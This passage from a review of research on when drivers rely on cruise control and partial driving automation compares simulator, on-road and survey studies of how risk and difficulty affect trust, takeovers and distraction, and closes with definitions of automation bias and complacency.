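Researchers have also studied Level 1, where drivers use adaptive cruise control alone. In *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025) had 29 people drive the same simulated route six times, for about eight minutes each time. The route ran through a small town and onto a three-lane highway, with either 37 other vehicles, 80 other vehicles, or 80 other vehicles and three roadworks zones that closed lanes. At each level, participants drove once normally and once while adding pairs of two-digit numbers aloud, a stand-in for a demanding phone call. The researchers varied the order of the drives across participants.

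Averaged over the drives with and without arithmetic, participants had cruise control on for 52.5% of their moving time in light traffic, 50% in heavier traffic and 42.5% with roadworks. Only the difference between light traffic and roadworks was significant. The roadworks seem to be responsible for most of the drop, since more than doubling the traffic made almost no difference. Drivers switched the system on about as often in all three conditions, even though they had it on for less of the time with roadworks.

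The arithmetic had no effect on cruise-control use, though it raised drivers' ratings of how complicated it had been to drive safely, which they gave after each drive, by an average of about one point on a scale from 1 to 7. Some drivers reported using cruise control to help them cope with the sums, while others found it hard to activate in complex traffic, especially when distracted. These reactions may have cancelled out.

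Drivers may also have had practical reasons to switch off cruise control near roadworks. The speed limit there dropped to 70 km/h, and the simulated system did not adjust to new limits, so drivers had to lower the set speed in steps of 5 km/h. Unlike in a real car, pressing the brake pedal did nothing while the system was on, and only a button could turn it off. Many drivers would find such a system a nuisance in changing traffic, whether or not they felt in danger. Drivers in the study gave a similar reason for avoiding cruise control in town, saying they had to brake so often.

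Cruise control was associated with steadier lane-keeping in the two simpler settings, perhaps because drivers had one less task. Near roadworks, the benefit was smaller and not statistically significant, so drivers lost little by switching it off there.

Halin and colleagues varied the complexity of the road, and risk changed only as a by-product. The difference between complexity and risk matters in the earlier work they review. Several studies found that denser traffic affects how quickly and how well drivers take over from a Level 3 system, but a 2024 simulator study by Lin and Chen found that fog did not significantly affect takeover performance.

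### A model of when drivers switch the system on and off

In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) tried to model, one driver at a time, what makes a person take over at a particular moment, which average differences between conditions don't show. Sixteen people aged 19 to 31 each completed one continuous drive in a simulated city. Construction zones with moving workers forced vehicles to merge left at several points, and the rest of the route had light traffic. Participants could turn the automation on or off at any time. It never made a mistake, but they did not know that. At intersections, the simulation paused while they rated their trust, their mental workload and the current risk of an accident, each from 0 to 100.

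The researchers describe the car as Level 3, but they gave participants no secondary task and told them to pay attention and always be ready to take control. This made the driver's job much like that at Level 2.

The model is a hybrid in the sense that it combines gradually changing feelings with an on/off decision. Each feeling follows a simple rule, updated every second. For trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, the rule is

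trust next second = a × trust now + b × roadworks + c

Roadworks is 1 inside a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. In the rule for trust, a sets how much of the current trust carries over to the next second, b is the amount a construction zone adds each second, and c is a constant. Perceived risk and workload follow rules of the same form with their own values of a, b and c. When a is between 0 and 1, trust moves towards (b × roadworks + c) / (1 − a), closing a fraction 1 − a of the remaining gap each second. This is the same kind of curve as in Lee and Moray's work, in one-second steps.

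In the second part of the model, each driver has personal thresholds for trust, perceived risk and workload. The driver uses the automation if trust or workload is above its threshold or perceived risk is below its threshold, and takes over only when none of these is true. A driver who is frightened by a construction zone but still trusts the car would leave the system on.

In an invented example, a is 0.98, b is −0.004 and c is 0.014, so trust rests at 0.7 on an ordinary road and falls towards 0.5 in a construction zone. If a driver needs trust above 0.6 to keep the system on, and the other two reasons don't apply, they take over about 35 seconds after entering the zone. By then, a car at 50 km/h has travelled nearly 500 metres and may have left the roadworks. A driver whose reliance depends instead on perceived risk, with an a of 0.9 and a threshold halfway between the two resting levels,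 would take over after about 7 seconds and 100 metres.

The data give some support for the difference in pace. Among the nine drivers whose feelings the model tracked well, perceived risk typically changed fastest and trust slowest. On average, construction zones lowered trust and raised perceived risk and workload.

For six of the 16 drivers, the fitted model explained switching by trust alone, and for three by perceived risk alone. Two drivers responded to both, and one responded to trust and workload. For the other four, switching in the model did not depend on any threshold. Drivers who met the same roadworks seem to have had different reasons for taking over, but each made only one short drive, so some of these differences may be noise.

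The model gave the correct setting, on or off, more than 80% of the time for 13 of the 16 drivers. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that always gives the same answer will nearly always be right about a driver who rarely touches the switch. For three of the 13, no threshold came into play and the model predicted no changes. It was right 100% of the time for two of them and 90% of the time for the third.

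In a harder test, the researchers fitted the model to the first half of a drive and used it to predict the second half, for the seven drivers whom the model had described best. Accuracy exceeded 80% for four of them, but for two it was only 41% and 36%, which is worse than guessing at random. In the most promising case, the model predicted all three of a driver's takeovers in the second half from seven sets of ratings and about five minutes of observed behaviour.

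Jeevanandam and Jain hope that a car could use such a model to adapt to its driver, for example by warning a very trusting driver earlier. The experiment offers moderate evidence that some people stop using automation when a road becomes harder, even when the automation works perfectly. As with cruise control, the construction zones raised danger and difficulty at the same time.

### Where drivers look when the danger rises

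Avetisyan, Yang and Zhou (2024), in *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving*, studied situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Unlike Ebinger and colleagues, they put different people in the low-risk and high-risk conditions, so the order of conditions could not affect the results. The high-risk group watched videos of automated vehicles malfunctioning and then drove in fog. The low-risk group watched videos of automated vehicles spotting hazards that people might miss and then drove in sunshine.

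The simulated Level 3 car travelled at about 56 km/h while participants played Tetris on a tablet. Each person made two drives of about 15 minutes. In one, the car issued four correct takeover requests. In the other, it issued two correct requests and one false alarm, and missed one request it should have made. Every 30 seconds, participants rated their situation awareness from 0 to 3. The researchers recruited 67 people, but faulty sensors and simulator problems left 44 for the main analysis.

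The effect of risk on reported awareness fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.069), although the high-risk group reported more awareness than the low-risk group in the drive with errors. The groups did not differ significantly in perceived risk on the questionnaires, so the videos and fog may have done little to make participants feel at risk. The researchers conclude that exposure to high-risk content raised awareness, but that conclusion is stronger than these results justify.

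The gaze data support the same conclusion more directly. Drivers in the high-risk group looked at the centre of the road scene for longer at a time and spread their gaze more widely over the road and to both sides. Judging by the reported effect sizes, however, these tests included only about 25 drivers, and the researchers compared many gaze measures, so one or two would probably differ by chance. Drivers looked at the Tetris screen less often when the car made errors, but the researchers report no such reduction for the high-risk condition.

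Self-ratings are a doubtful measure of awareness. The researchers trained a model to predict the ratings from heart rate, skin conductance, gaze and personal details. The model associated higher ratings with looking at the game more often and at the road ahead less often. The two strongest predictors were age and knowledge of automated vehicles. The ratings may therefore reflect people's confidence as much as what they noticed.

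A 2013 simulator study by Jamson and colleagues, which predates today's Level 3 cars, compared manual driving with a car that handled both steering and speed. Drivers of the automated car paid more attention to in-car entertainment and less to the road, but they looked at the road more in heavy traffic than in light traffic. Because heavy traffic gives drivers more to look at, it is also unclear here whether they were responding to danger or to difficulty.

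### Risk and reliance outside driving

In laboratory tasks, researchers can raise the risk without changing how well the automation works, which is hard to do in a car. Ebinger and colleagues cite one such virtual-reality experiment, in which people's trust did not match their behaviour.

Participants in one experiment repaired equipment on an imaginary planet. To reach each fault, they had to work out which of several atmospheric conditions was present, coat a ramp with the matching alloy, and walk out along it. If they chose the wrong alloy and did not step back in time, the ramp broke and they fell. The ramp was either half a metre or 70 metres above the ground. For 34 of the 65 people in the analysis, an automated aid gave a complete diagnosis. For the other 31, another aid only narrowed the options. Both aids were always right, but participants did not know this and were told to check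 every time.

People with the complete diagnosis checked more of the underlying readings at 70 metres than at half a metre. They also took longer to decide, though the evidence for this was slightly weaker. They checked less as the session went on, especially near the ground, where the decline was much larger. Height made no difference to the other group, who had to take the readings at either height to finish the job. Trust ratings did not differ between the two heights.

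Drivers with calibrated trust should respond this way. The height of the ramp, like fog in the experiment by Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, gave no information about whether the automation was right, but it made mistakes more serious, which was a good reason to check more. The swerves in Ebinger's high-risk drive were direct evidence about the system, and trust fell there too. Perceived danger at 70 metres faded during the session, which suggests that the extra checking might also fade with longer exposure.

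Jeevanandam and Jain cite a flight-simulator experiment with 40 people that used a milder threat. Participants kept a moving target centred while a warning system with 70% reliability helped them monitor engine gauges. The researchers told half of them that poor performance would mean repeating the experiment, which is more a nuisance than a danger. Those participants rated the task as much riskier, 44 against 30 on a scale that runs to 60. Yet the threat had no clear overall effect on their trust, and the gaze data were inconclusive about whether it changed where they looked. When the tracking task was harder, the threatened group trusted the warnings slightly more and the other group slightly less, though the evidence for this pattern was moderate.

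Risk may also alter how closely behaviour follows trust. In a 2017 experiment by Chancey and colleagues, participants' trust explained how far they complied with an automated aid only when poor performance would supposedly prolong the session. In the fog experiment, the link between trust and monitoring was weaker under risk. The two experiments measured different behaviours, responding to the system's warnings and checking the system by monitoring the road, so they do not establish whether danger generally strengthens or weakens the link between trust and behaviour.

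Reliance on automation can depend more on the kind of harm that is possible than on whether any harm is possible. In *Delegation of moral tasks to automated agents* (Liehner, Brauner and colleagues, 2021), 43 people each made 108 decisions about how to transport a package through a warehouse, a city or a hospital. For each trip they could send an automated vehicle, whose past reliability was 60%, 80% or 100%, or have the job done manually, which always succeeded. Participants chose automation in 64% of cases when only the vehicle could be damaged, 73% when other people's property was at risk, 36% when people could be hurt, and 42% when both property damage and injury were possible.

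Reliance was higher under greater danger in one comparison and much lower in another. In interviews, participants said that they considered property damage negligible but that no profit could justify an injury. When the vehicle had a record of 100% reliability, they still used it in about four out of five cases where people were at risk. They gave up automation mainly when there was both a known chance of error and a chance of hurting someone.

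The manual option earned alternately 10% more and 10% less than the automated option's average, so someone who cared only about average profit would have chosen automation about half the time at every level of reliability. Participants chose it 89% of the time at full reliability, 45% at 80% and 27% at 60%. They seem to have disliked uncertainty itself, beyond its effect on their earnings in the game. However, the gains and losses were not real, and a single choice to delegate differs from supervising a car for an hour.

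Several other studies bear on whether people rely less when errors cost more:

- Ezer, Fisk and Rogers (2008), in a general decision-making task, found less reliance on automated suggestions when wrong decisions cost more, according to Ebinger and colleagues.
- Ebinger and colleagues also cite a desk-based driving game in which drivers took over more often as events became more extreme, such as burning cars or bodies on the road.
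- *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation*, a dissertation from George Mason University, reports two studies of trust in an automated teammate. Failures during training lowered trust, but the evidence that higher risk lowered it was mixed.

Ebinger and colleagues cite an experiment on navigation advice by Perkins, Miller, Hashemi and Burns (2010) as their main counterexample, saying it found no reduction in reliance on the suggested routes in riskier situations. The paper on the virtual-reality experiment describes the same work as showing that people relied less on route-planning automation when the route was hazardous. Because these summaries are incompatible, the 2010 experiment should not count for much on either side.

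Tasks in which people choose between automated and human advice provide clearer evidence against a general rule. Lyons and Stokes (2012) had participants plan military routes using an automated tool and a human adviser. Participants relied more on the tool when the risk was higher. Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn (2016), in *In Automation We Trust?*, ran a similar task online with 126 students. An automated map and an intelligence officer on video recommended different routes for a convoy through a hostile city. Students who perceived more risk trusted the officer more, but trust in the map was unrelated to perceived risk.

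The two results conflict, and both studies have weaknesses. Pearson and colleagues point out that the earlier experiment had only 40 participants and that the human adviser's recommendations may have been inconsistent. In their own study, they did not vary the risk but only asked students how risky the task had seemed, so the link between perceived risk and trust could arise because people who tend to see danger also tend to believe an officer. They also measured trust, whereas Lyons and Stokes measured reliance.

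The findings probably differ partly because participants had different alternatives to the automation. Drivers who stop relying on the car can drive themselves, and most people consider their own driving dependable. Participants in the delegation study could use a manual option that never failed. In both cases, giving up the automation feels like the safe choice when risk rises. Someone choosing between a map and an officer has no such safe option, and may rely more on whichever source seems more convincing when in danger. If this is right, results from driving should resemble those from tasks with a trustworthy manual alternative, and drivers who doubt their own skill should give up the system less readily when the road becomes dangerous. None of the driving experiments here tested that prediction.

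| Study | Automation level | How risk varied | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebinger and colleagues | Level 3, but drivers remained responsible for safety | Rain, slight swerves and threatened loss of pay, always in the second drive | Trust fell, takeovers rose, drivers looked at the video less |
| Halin and colleagues | Level 1 | More traffic, then roadworks | Time with cruise control on fell from 52.5% to 42.5% |
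| Jeevanandam and Jain | Level 3, with instructions to pay attention | Construction zones | Trust tended to fall and perceived risk to rise; reasons for takeovers differed by driver |
| Avetisyan and colleagues | Level 3 | Fog and videos of malfunctions, against sunshine and reassuring videos | Longer and wider looks at the road; weak effect on reported awareness |
| Jamson and colleagues | Automated steering and speed | Heavy against light traffic | Drivers looked at the road more |
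| Virtual-reality repair task | Not driving | Height of a possible fall | More checking of a complete diagnosis; same trust |
| Flight-simulator task | Not driving | Threat of repeating the session | No clear overall change in trust or gaze |
| Liehner and colleagues | Not driving | Possible harm to property or people | Reliance rose slightly for property and fell sharply for people |
| Pearson and colleagues | Not driving | Perceived risk only | More trust in the human adviser; no link with trust in the map |

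## How drivers use assistance on real roads and over weeks

Simulator drives carry no risk of injury, and most last less than an hour. On real roads, a missed hazard can injure people, drivers usually decide for themselves when to switch a system on, and they have months to get used to it. In road studies, as in simulator studies, drivers use assistance less where driving is harder. There is less evidence on whether drivers who keep the system on also watch the road less when conditions are easy.

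### Which roads drivers choose

In 2021, Klingegård and Larsson asked Swedish drivers where they felt comfortable using their systems (*System limitation experiences by Swedish drivers using ACC and LKA*). Of those who answered, 1,002 used adaptive cruise control and 461 used lane keeping assistance.

| Where drivers were comfortable | Adaptive cruise control | Lane keeping assistance |
|---|---|---|
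| Highways | 97% | 88% |
| Country roads | 91% | 81% |
| Slow traffic | 55% | 34% |
| Heavy traffic | 41% | 32% |
| City streets | 37% | 25% |
| Curvy roads | 32% | 26% |
| Traffic lights or roundabouts | 23% | 14% |
| Roadworks | 17% | 8% |

This order matches how hard the roads are to drive on better than how dangerous they are. Country roads, where oncoming traffic passes at high speed with no barrier, are among the deadliest in most countries, yet nine in ten users were happy to use cruise control there. City streets require far more braking and steering, but speeds there are low enough that people in the car usually survive a mistake.

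The percentages are rough. An insurance company recruited the drivers through Facebook, and about 85% of the cruise-control users were men. Only 57% of these users ticked low-intensity traffic, although nearly all ticked highways, so an unticked box may not mean that the driver felt uncomfortable.

Survey respondents also reported which situations had made them turn a system off when they wanted to use it. For cruise control, 45% named dirty sensors, 43% complex traffic and 31% weather. For lane keeping, 48% named weather and 45% glare. Some of these drivers may have felt in danger, but for others the system had stopped working properly.

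### Trust in the car and trust in the situation

*On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation* (2022) distinguishes drivers' trust in the car from how risky they find the road. Thirty people, 18 of whom had used adaptive cruise control before, drove a Toyota Corolla around Delft and Rotterdam. Its Level 2 support combined adaptive cruise control with weak lane centring that needed the driver's help to hold the lane. If the driver stopped steering, the car began to swerve and the lane centring eventually switched off.

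The 83 km route covered a quiet highway, a busy highway with three to five lanes each way, and a curvy road with narrow lanes and roundabouts. The researchers told participants when to drive manually and when to use the system. Every 40 seconds, an experimenter in the back seat asked how much they trusted the situation and, if the system was on, how much they trusted the automation.

Average trust in the automation was 75% and did not differ significantly between the three kinds of road. Trust in the situation was higher, at 84% with the system on, but varied slightly between roads. Across manual and assisted driving, it was 2.8 points lower on the busy highway than on the quiet one. The researchers suggest that drivers trusted the situation more than the automation because they were confident in their own driving.

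In a questionnaire after the drive, participants said they were comfortable using the system on quiet highways, in congestion and on curvy roads. They were less comfortable in unstable traffic, where speeds keep changing, and on roundabouts, where the researchers had advised against using it. So the drivers' willingness to use the system varied with conditions, while their trust in it stayed about the same across roads. In the fog experiment by Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, fog also left trust unchanged, but it changed how closely monitoring followed trust.

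The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers decided when the system was on, so the experiment shows where drivers would be comfortable using it but not where they would actually use it. The trust ratings came from three broad types of road, while the questionnaire asked about more specific situations, so drivers might have reported less trust if asked on a roundabout.

The Department for Transport's review cites the experiment as evidence that drivers trust Level 2 systems more in simpler surroundings, but the drivers' trust in the situation varied, not their trust in the systems. The review also treats the drivers' answers about secondary tasks as observed behaviour, but the drivers were only saying what they intended to do.

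The drivers stayed physically involved. They overruled the lane centring 3.1 times a minute, and the rate did not differ significantly between roads. With a system this weak, small steering overrides are a normal part of driving and a poor indicator of danger. The drivers also switched off cruise control by braking much more often on the curvy road, but only because they had to slow down for the roundabouts.

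While using cruise control, drivers kept a foot on or above the pedals 66% of the time. This share was highest on the quiet highway, at 77%, where it should have been lowest if drivers were guarding against danger. It was lowest in congestion, at 51%. Drivers always drove the quiet highway first, and the researchers think they settled into a more comfortable posture as the trip went on. Changes in a driver's trust were not associated with changes in foot position.

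Cruise control also reduced close following, which drivers rarely reported as risky. On the quiet highway, drivers came within 0.8 seconds of the vehicle ahead 81 times an hour when driving manually and 11 times an hour with cruise control on. They could report risk at any moment by squeezing a sensor on their thumb, but did so in only 3% of these close approaches. That figure probably understates how often they sensed risk, since half of them said they sometimes forgot to squeeze.

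The researchers could not reliably detect perceived risk from bodily signals, which they had hoped to use instead of asking drivers. On average, skin conductance rose when drivers reported risk, but fewer than half of the individual events stood out from ordinary driving. A neural network that used skin conductance, heart rate and pupil size could not reliably distinguish risky moments from others. For now, researchers studying drivers on the road have to rely mostly on what drivers report and do.

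### When drivers take over from cruise control

Varotto, Farah and colleagues (2017), in *Resuming manual control or not?*, studied drivers who could use adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 system, as they liked. Twenty-three BMW employees, none of whom had worked on developing the system, drove 35.5 km of motorway near Munich at peak hours. The system worked down to a standstill, and the drivers had it on about 84% of the time.

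The researchers divided the drives into one-second steps and looked at the steps in which cruise control was on and the radar detected a vehicle ahead. Excluding moments close to a lane change, drivers switched the system off 55 times in 23,568 seconds. They overruled it by pressing the accelerator 106 times, often in the first few seconds after switching it on.

A statistical model then estimated what made drivers more likely to switch off the assistance. Compared with a typical moment, a vehicle about to cut in raised the chance nearly sixfold, and two raised it 34-fold. Being within 1,600 metres of an exit raised it nearly sevenfold. The researchers couldn't observe what drivers expected, so they counted the vehicles that cut in during the next three seconds and assumed drivers had expected them.

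Drivers who switch off assistance as another car edges towards their lane are anticipating danger. At exits, which are not dangerous in themselves, drivers switch it off because they are about to leave the motorway. In an earlier road experiment that Varotto and colleagues cite, 51% of switch-offs happened as drivers left the motorway.

Two other studies they cite show that drivers are far more likely to take over in dangerous situations, even though most takeovers are routine. Xiong and Boyle examined events in which cruise control slowed the car by itself. Drivers braked in 56% of the near-crashes, 42% of the less severe conflicts and 7% of the low-risk events. Viti and colleagues, using data from a Dutch field test, found that only 5% to 10% of switch-offs involved hard braking. Near-crashes are rare, so ordinary traffic still accounts for most takeovers.

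#### A model with two limits

Varotto, Farah and colleagues (2018), in *Continuous-discrete choices of control transitions and speed regulations*, used the same drives to model why drivers act. The model follows Fuller's theory of risk allostasis, in which each driver has an acceptable range for a combined feeling of risk and difficulty (Varotto, Farah and colleagues, 2018, *Modelling decisions of control transitions and target speed regulations*).

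Inside the range, the driver leaves the system alone. Above the upper limit, the driver either switches it off or keeps it on and lowers the set speed. Below the lower limit, the driver either presses the accelerator or raises the set speed. The model estimates the feeling each second as

feeling of risk and difficulty = −0.061 × H − 0.030 × V − 0.291 × A + 0.452 × C + random variation

H is the time gap to the vehicle ahead, in seconds, and counts only above 30 km/h. V is that vehicle's speed minus the driver's own, in km/h, so it is negative when the driver is catching up. A is that vehicle's acceleration minus the driver's own, in m/s². C is the number of vehicles that will cut in during the next three seconds.

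The units of the feeling are arbitrary, but the terms can be compared. One vehicle about to cut in adds as much to the feeling as catching up with the vehicle ahead at 15 km/h (0.452 / 0.030). A gap that is one second shorter adds only as much as catching up at 2 km/h. This small effect is surprising because the gap was the main influence on perceived risk in the simulator study by He and colleagues. The gap probably matters less here because cruise control keeps it close to the driver's chosen setting, so it is rarely unusually short unless another vehicle cuts in.

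The chance of switching off in a given second is the chance that the feeling exceeds the upper limit, multiplied by the chance that the driver then switches off instead of lowering the set speed. Earlier estimates in *Modelling Choices of Control Transitions and Speed Regulations* (Varotto, Farah and colleagues, 2017) give a rough idea of the chance of exceeding the limit. For a typical driver at 100 km/h, 1.8 seconds behind another vehicle, it is about 1.4% per second when both vehicles travel at the same speed and about 6% per second when the driver is closing the gap at 20 km/h.

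The second number comes from the formula

probability of switching off = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

On an ordinary stretch of road, u is −1.59, so a driver who finds the risk too high switches the system off 17% of the time and otherwise lowers the set speed. Near an exit, u is 3.41 higher, and such a driver switches the system off 86% of the time. These figures are for an average driver who is already at the set speed and has the same acceleration as the vehicle ahead.

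Drivers mostly made small adjustments. They lowered the set speed 471 times and raised it 698 times, but switched the system off 55 times and used the accelerator 106 times. Studies that count only takeovers therefore miss most of what drivers do when they find the system's driving too risky or too timid.

Drivers who described themselves as patient and careful on a driving-style questionnaire had a narrower acceptable range, so they adjusted the system sooner in both directions.

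The model is consistent with drivers relying less on assistance as risk grows, but does not prove that they do. Varotto and colleagues inferred how much risk drivers felt from gaps and speeds, without asking them, then used these estimates to explain the drivers' actions. Drivers who want to go faster than the car ahead, or who dislike how the system brakes, could produce similar numbers. In an earlier paper, the researchers proposed that drivers switch the system off when traffic ahead is slower than they would like. The model also combines risk and difficulty in one quantity, so it can't show which one drivers are responding to.

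### Attention after several weeks

After about an hour in the Corolla, participants said that with the system on they would watch the road about as much as in manual driving, or slightly more, and would do no more secondary tasks. Toyota funded the research and employed one of its three authors, but the more important limitation is that an experimenter sat in the back throughout. Studies that lend people a car for weeks are a better test of whether drivers do what they say they will.

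*A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) reports a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity. The researchers trained 30 people with no experience of automation to each use one of five cars with Level 2 systems. Participants first drove two stretches of highway, one more demanding than the other, with and without the system. They then commuted in the car for six to eight weeks, with cameras recording, and finally repeated the first test.

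The researchers measured attention with a detection response task, in which drivers respond to a simple signal that appears at intervals while they drive. The more attention the driving takes, the slower they respond. At first, drivers seemed to pay more attention to driving with the system on than in manual driving, perhaps because supervising an unfamiliar system takes effort. After the weeks of practice, they paid less attention to driving with the system than they had at first, at least on the simpler highway. Recordings of brain activity did not show the same changes.

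Of the road results here, this one is closest to the simulator pattern, because drivers became less attentive with practice where driving was easy. However, the two highways differed in how demanding they were to drive, but not necessarily in how dangerous they were.

During the weeks of commuting, drivers used the system more than 70% of the time, and less when driving was more demanding. That share barely changed over the weeks, but the car's warnings became more frequent, which the researchers attribute to more relaxed supervision. Drivers also did more secondary tasks over time. This increase did not depend on whether the system was on, so it may show that people were getting used to the car rather than relying on its automation.

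#### The Volvo drivers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent each driver in a Boston-area study one of two Volvo S90s for four weeks. The cars had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that adds lane centring, with which drivers are expected to keep their hands on the wheel. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) compared three groups of nine or ten drivers. Volvo dealers updated the cars' software between groups, so the researchers could see whether the behaviour persisted across versions.

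The researchers analysed video of driving above 40 km/h on motorways and similar limited-access roads. They recorded how often drivers did something that needed their eyes and a hand, such as holding a phone, eating or grooming. The table shows the share of driving time these activities took up and the hours each group drove using Pilot Assist.

| | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
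|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 12.1% | 5.7% (1.6 hours) | 16.8% | 18.8% (1.0 hours) |
| Group B | 12.8% | 7.4% (2.4 hours) | 9.6% | 24.7% (0.6 hours) |
| Group C | 15.2% | 31.8% (18.0 hours) | 18.7% | 33.7% (7.9 hours) |

Groups A and B seem to have started cautiously and relaxed in the second fortnight. From the start, Group C was distracted for about a third of its time with Pilot Assist, roughly twice as much as when driving manually.

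The figures for groups A and B in the second fortnight come from very little driving. Group B's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for a total of about 36 minutes and were distracted for 24.7% of that time, or about nine minutes. Nearly all of that distraction came from activities such as eating and grooming, so one person eating breakfast could account for much of the increase. For group A, the increase in distraction with Pilot Assist was not statistically significant.

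Group C provides better evidence because it drove with Pilot Assist for nearly 26 hours, but it had only nine members. The difference from manual driving was statistically significant in the first fortnight but not in the second. Group C's members also drove more than twice as many hours as the others, had the newest software, and received training that stressed the system's benefits, while the training for groups A and B stressed its limits. Any of these differences could explain why they were more distracted, and they were also somewhat more distracted when driving manually.

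Cruise control alone had a smaller and less consistent effect on distraction. Group C's distraction with it was 18.7% in the first fortnight and 17.9% in the second, close to the figures for manual driving. This suggests that drivers look away more when the car takes over steering as well as speed, though few drivers in groups A and B used cruise control enough to provide much evidence.

IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), an earlier analysis of group A that received wide attention, found that drivers were more than three times as likely to be disengaged while using Pilot Assist after a month as at the start, and 17 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel. These are corrected figures, which IIHS published after finding errors in how it had coded the video. In the 2024 analysis, group A's hands were off the wheel for 0.5% of the time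 with Pilot Assist in the first fortnight and 6.2% in the second, which is less than four minutes in an hour of driving. The two publications are not independent evidence because they studied the same drivers.

The 2020 article also covered ten people who drove a Land Rover with adaptive cruise control only. It reported that they looked at or picked up their phones more with cruise control on than in manual driving, and did so increasingly as they got used to it. IIHS later left these data out because they had not gone through the same checks as the Volvo data, so the finding deserves little weight.

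The Volvo analysis shows how far some drivers' attention drifts on motorways and similar roads, where these systems are easiest to use. It covered no other roads and did not separate heavy from light traffic or rain from sunshine, so it can't show whether drivers watched more closely when the danger rose.

### The selection problem

Drivers mostly switch assistance on when the road is easy, and they also eat and use their phones more on easy roads. Comparing driving with the system on and off therefore partly means comparing easy roads with hard ones.

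In an invented example, a driver spends half the time on quiet roads and half on busy ones, and is distracted for 30% of the time on quiet roads and 10% on busy roads, whether or not the system is on. The driver has the system on for 80% of the quiet time and 20% of the busy time. Distraction then takes up 26% of the time with the system on (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10%) and 14% with it off (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10%). The system appears to nearly double distraction although it has no effect on it, and the gap is not much smaller than the one in group C. Restricting the Volvo analysis to motorways reduces this problem but does not remove it, because motorway traffic varies a great deal.

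Selection can also arise when a driver decides to answer a message and then switches the system on to do so. Even then, the system may be making the driver more willing to pick up the phone.

Groups A and B used Pilot Assist less in the second fortnight than in the first, and the drivers who kept using it were probably the ones who liked it. Some of the rise in distraction may therefore reflect a change in who was using the system rather than a change in drivers' habits.

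The same problem affects apparent benefits. Varotto and colleagues note that field tests found longer following gaps with cruise control on, but that drivers tended to use it at medium to high speeds in fairly light traffic, where gaps may be longer anyway. The researchers in the Corolla study avoided this problem by deciding when participants used the system. The drop in close approaches is therefore good evidence of cruise control's effect, but the study reveals little about when drivers would choose to use it.

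Drivers by no means use assistance only in easy conditions. In one of the 59 studies in the Department for Transport's review, Kim and colleagues found people using Level 2 systems in rain and fog and on residential streets. This kind of misuse, together with phone use and other secondary tasks, played a part in nearly 60% of the safety-critical events they examined. In another of the studies, Dunn and colleagues found that experienced users were almost twice as likely to do secondary tasks with the system on as when driving manually, while new users tended to do fewer with it on.

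Of the 59 studies, only five followed drivers in everyday use over long periods, and only one took place in Britain. The reviewers warn against applying the results too readily to newer systems that start manoeuvres such as lane changes by themselves. Those systems may work in more of the conditions where drivers now switch assistance off, so drivers would have less reason to take over when the road becomes more difficult.

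## Is heavier reliance at low risk a bias or a sensible use of attention?

Drivers use assistance mostly where driving is easy, and in several experiments they also watched the road less when it felt safe. Heavy reliance alone does not show automation bias, a term from psychology for one way of relying wrongly on machines, because people may be right to rely heavily on a machine.

### What automation bias is

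Automation bias means favouring what an automated system does or advises over other available information. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies of the problem and distinguish the missed actions it leads to (errors of omission) from the wrong ones (errors of commission).

A person makes an error of omission by failing to act because the system gave no sign of a problem. For example, a driver with a Level 2 system runs over debris in plain view because the car neither braked nor sounded a warning. A person makes an error of commission by following a wrong instruction from the system without checking it, or despite evidence against it. For example, a driver brakes hard on a clear motorway because of a false collision warning.

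In both cases the person could have known better. If a lorry hid the debris until it was too late to react, the driver made no error of omission, however much they trusted the car.

Complacency means monitoring a system less than its actual reliability warrants. A driver can be complacent for years without making an error, because nothing goes wrong. Overtrust is an attitude that can lead to complacency, automation bias or neither.

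Suppose a Level 2 car fails to detect a stopped van. A driver who is reading a message is complacent, unless the system's record justifies looking away. A driver who is looking straight at the van but waits for the car to brake shows automation bias, because the sight of the van should outweigh the car's lack of reaction. A driver who has the system on, sees the van and brakes is relying on the system without making a mistake.

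Romeo and Conti use automation bias and complacency interchangeably for simplicity. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, explains both in terms of attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and a manual task competes with the automated one for their attention. Distinguishing the two terms is useful in a car because a driver who is looking away needs different help from one who is looking but waiting.

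### Tests of automation bias

People also miss hazards when they drive by hand, so researchers have to compare the same events with and without automation to show that it causes an error. *Automation* reports an experiment in which some participants had an automated decision aid and others did the same tasks without one. The researchers traced errors of omission to the presence of the aid and ruled out general carelessness. However, participants with the aid did modestly better on all the events where it made no error. An aid can therefore cause a bias and still improve results overall, depending on how often it is wrong and how serious each error is.

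Few driving studies have tested for automation bias. In *Automation's Not Perfect But Neither Are We* (2023), an online study of 99 people and a short experiment with 21 suggested that it can occur in automated driving. Several of the same researchers then ran a laboratory study with 34 people, reported in *Cognitive Biases in User Interaction with Automated Vehicles* (Manger and colleagues, 2025).

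Participants watched eight videos, each about 20 seconds long, of a Tesla using Full Self-Driving, which is a Level 2 system despite its name. In four of them the car did something wrong:

- It turned left across oncoming traffic.
- It signalled and turned into the wrong road.
- It suddenly sped up in a bumpy car park.
- It overtook with traffic coming the other way.

Participants rated how far they agreed that the car had behaved appropriately, from −2 to +2. Agreeing with a wrong manoeuvre could be a sign of automation bias. In half of the videos, text and speech explained what the car was doing. The average rating was −0.14 without explanations and 0.56 with them, and Manger and colleagues concluded that participants did not seem to develop the bias.

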